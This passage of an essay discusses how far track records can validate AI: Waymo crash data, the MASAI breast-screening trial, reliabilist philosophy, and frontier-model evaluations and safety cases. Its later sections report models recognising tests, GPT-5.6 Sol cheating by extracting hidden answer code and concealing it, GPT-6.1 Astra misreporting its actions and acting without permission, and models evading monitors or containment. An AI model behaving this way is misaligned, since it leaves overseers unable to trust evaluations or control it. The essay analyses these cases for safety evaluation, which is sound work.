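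These comparisons depend on how Waymo estimates the human rate. Waymo excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, which raises the estimated human rate of crashes causing any injury by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo does not apply the correction to the figures for serious injuries.

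Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Driverless car companies have to report even trivial contact, so the researchers looked for the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they read 736 crash reports and judged that only 22% met that standard. Of those 22%, 64 crashes involved driverless Waymos, over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

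ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. A good record in several cities therefore doesn't guarantee a good record in the next one. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads already mapped.

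Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also cites critics who say that comparing new cars full of sensors with average traffic, including old cars and distracted drivers, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. This criticism matters more to someone judging the driving software than to a city that wants to know whether the cars would make its present traffic safer.

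Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that overall crash figures can be used as publicity and can obscure unusual cases. In late 2025, for example, Austin's school district complained that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Such behavior is dangerous, but it does not affect crash figures until a car hits someone. Waymo recalled its software to fix the fault.

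The cars also meet the rule's assumptions only roughly. A fault can affect many cars at once, as it did in December 2025 when a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and Waymos stopped all over the city. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so many versions drove the 271 million miles. The record is strong evidence that the versions so far caused fewer injuries on the roads they used, but weaker evidence about the next version.

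### A randomised trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI, whereas Waymo's journeys were not chosen at random. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). In the AI group, a program scored each examination for risk, sent the riskiest ones to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still made all the decisions.

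The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard method between April 2021 and December 2022. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier results, in which AI-supported screening required 44% less screen reading and found 29% more cancers.

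Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93.

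The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded, because the interval's upper end of 1.18 is below 1.20. They did not show that it was better, because a difference at least this large would turn up by chance 41% of the time if both methods were equally good.

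Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. But finding more harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. The percentages imply that screening caught about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Sensitivity would still have risen to about 78% if all 76 extra cancers were harmless and AI prevented no interval cancers. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Gommers and colleagues also counted fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types in the AI group (43 against 59), but they presented this only as a description, so ICT&health's headline overstates the finding.

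AI-supported screening is thus scientifically validated for a stated property under stated conditions, although the trial did not show how the program recognises a tumour. The conditions are fairly narrow, since the trial tested one AI system in Swedish screening, with a radiologist reading every image. A hospital that let the program read alone would need another trial.

### Trust based on reliability

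The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered how it works, and they still use anaesthetics without an agreed explanation. London thinks demanding explanations can do harm if it leads hospitals to choose a less accurate system, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. The theory was plausible, but a randomised trial showed in 1989 that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

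Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had developed a more general defence the year before, in a paper about computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people may trust a result they cannot check step by step if it comes from a process that usually gives correct results. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the program, agreement between different models, the track record of similar methods and expert judgement. None of this evidence requires transparency, so it can justify trust even when a system is essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense.

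It is hard to say which process has to be reliable. When a network labels an elderly patient's scan from a new machine, the process can be described as labelling a scan, labelling an elderly patient's scan, or labelling an image from a scanner absent from its training data. The network may be reliable under the first description and unreliable under the last. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it also affects theories of human knowledge. Knowing the network's mechanism would help engineers decide which description matters. Without that knowledge, they have to guess which differences to test.

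Another objection is that accurate predictions can lead to bad decisions. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the data because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Sending such patients home on the basis of that prediction would have endangered them. The researchers noticed the pattern because this program consisted of readable rules, and they decided against using a more accurate neural network that might have learned the same thing. London could reply that hospitals should test what happens when doctors act on a program's advice, as MASAI did, but here a trial might have found the problem only by harming patients.

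Andrew Smart and colleagues (2020) granted that reliability may be enough to justify believing a machine's output, but argued that reliability alone does not justify using the machine when its decisions have serious moral consequences. They also wanted dependable human procedures around the machine. The Swedish trial had these, since a radiologist was responsible for every decision, but many uses of AI are attractive because they save the cost of such procedures.

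### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a mammography program, a frontier language model might behave differently because it is in a trial. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train two models not to act covertly, for instance by secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions less likely and that its absence made them more likely, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

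The problem has continued with newer models. After preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work, because the model so often said it was being evaluated. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

Suppose that a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. Of 3,000 tests without a failure, only 30 provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in such cases is therefore 10%, not 0.1%. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit on that rate. Testers can't measure how often the model recognises tests just by counting the cases in which it mentions one, because it may recognise others without mentioning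 them.

Good results are weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably get them too. If there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, passing the tests lowers that chance to about 1% if a dangerous model would pass 10% of the time, but only to 9.5% if it would pass 95% of the time. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But METR added that it might worry more if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

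Tests can also fail to resemble use simply because they are shorter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time. OpenAI paused access after employees using the model saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. Working for longer gave the model more chances to do something unwanted. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so at each step, it will happen in about 1% of 100-step tests but about 63% of 10,000-step tasks. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole tasks before it restored limited access.

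### A measurement that broke down

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts.

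| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the longest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust.

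A shortage of long tasks made the problem worse. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. But according to The Decoder, only five take 16 hours or more. If a model tries each of those five once, the scoring of one disputed attempt changes its success rate by 20 percentage points.

More tasks would reduce the statistical error but would not settle how to score cheating. Extracting hidden code takes a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Counting it as a failure may understate what the model could do, but a success may credit the model with work it cannot do. The MASAI researchers did not have this problem because they could define an interval cancer before the trial began.

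### Seven weeks at the top

AI can also advance faster than careful trials can be completed. Epoch AI found that the leading model on its capabilities index stays in first place for a median of seven weeks. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. At Epoch's median pace, the leading language model would have changed about 35 times in that period.

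A model can stay in use after a better one appears, so a cautious customer can choose an older one with a longer record. Popular models also build up a record quickly. In July 2025, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so it took little more than a day to reach three billion. Such heavy use is a good way to discover common failures that users notice and report. It is much less useful for finding a subtle error in a program that nobody rereads, and it reveals a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the failure must not happen even once.

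Some knowledge carries over from one model to the next. Besides scaling laws, Nguyen mentions that networks tend to forget old skills when engineers retrain them on new data, and that language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. Testers can look for these problems in a model they have never seen. METR also relied on experience with other models when its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol broke down. It used the long-term trend and other test results OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

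Such regularities work best for averages and common faults. Suppose 20 models in a row have caused no catastrophe. If the next model is like them, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 14% on the chance that it will cause one, which is not very reassuring. The next model will probably also be more capable, so it may not be like them.

### Safety cases

If no single kind of evidence is enough, developers can combine several. Safety engineers do this in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Waymo uses a safety case to decide when its cars are ready, and uses crash statistics as a check afterwards. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for AI models. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world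 safety is probably infeasible, and that a safety case would ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier-model training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines combine training the model to behave well, containing it and monitoring it, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains. Under them, developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds for stopping. The guidelines do not cover the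 use of finished models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If training, containment and monitoring each fail 1% of the time, independently, all three fail together one time in a million. But a model capable enough to escape containment may also be capable enough to evade the monitor, and if one cause defeats all three, the combined risk can be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to test for independence before assuming it.

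Outsiders have begun to check some of the claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR and Apollo. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not reward the model for working against its developers,
- demanding tests do not provoke it to do so,
- it has not tried to do so during internal use,
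- its reasoning would give it away if it did.

The last claim supports the two before it, because a clean record in tests and internal use is much stronger evidence if people would have noticed an attempt. Goodfire, another of the four, will examine the models' internal workings, which could provide evidence that does not depend on the models' behavior. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo, for example, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

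Tests can be useful without proving that a system is safe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that OpenAI cancelled the September release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model was not always honest about what it had done and took actions without asking for permission. OpenAI did not need a theory of the network to find these problems or to decide against releasing the model. thezvi is unsure whether OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if fully carried out.

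A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it the year before. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many of the hazards they identified unresolved. Engineers understood the Nimrod's fuel pipes and hot air ducts far better than anyone understands a language model. They could have found the danger by examining the aircraft, but the safety case relied too much on the aircraft's flying record.
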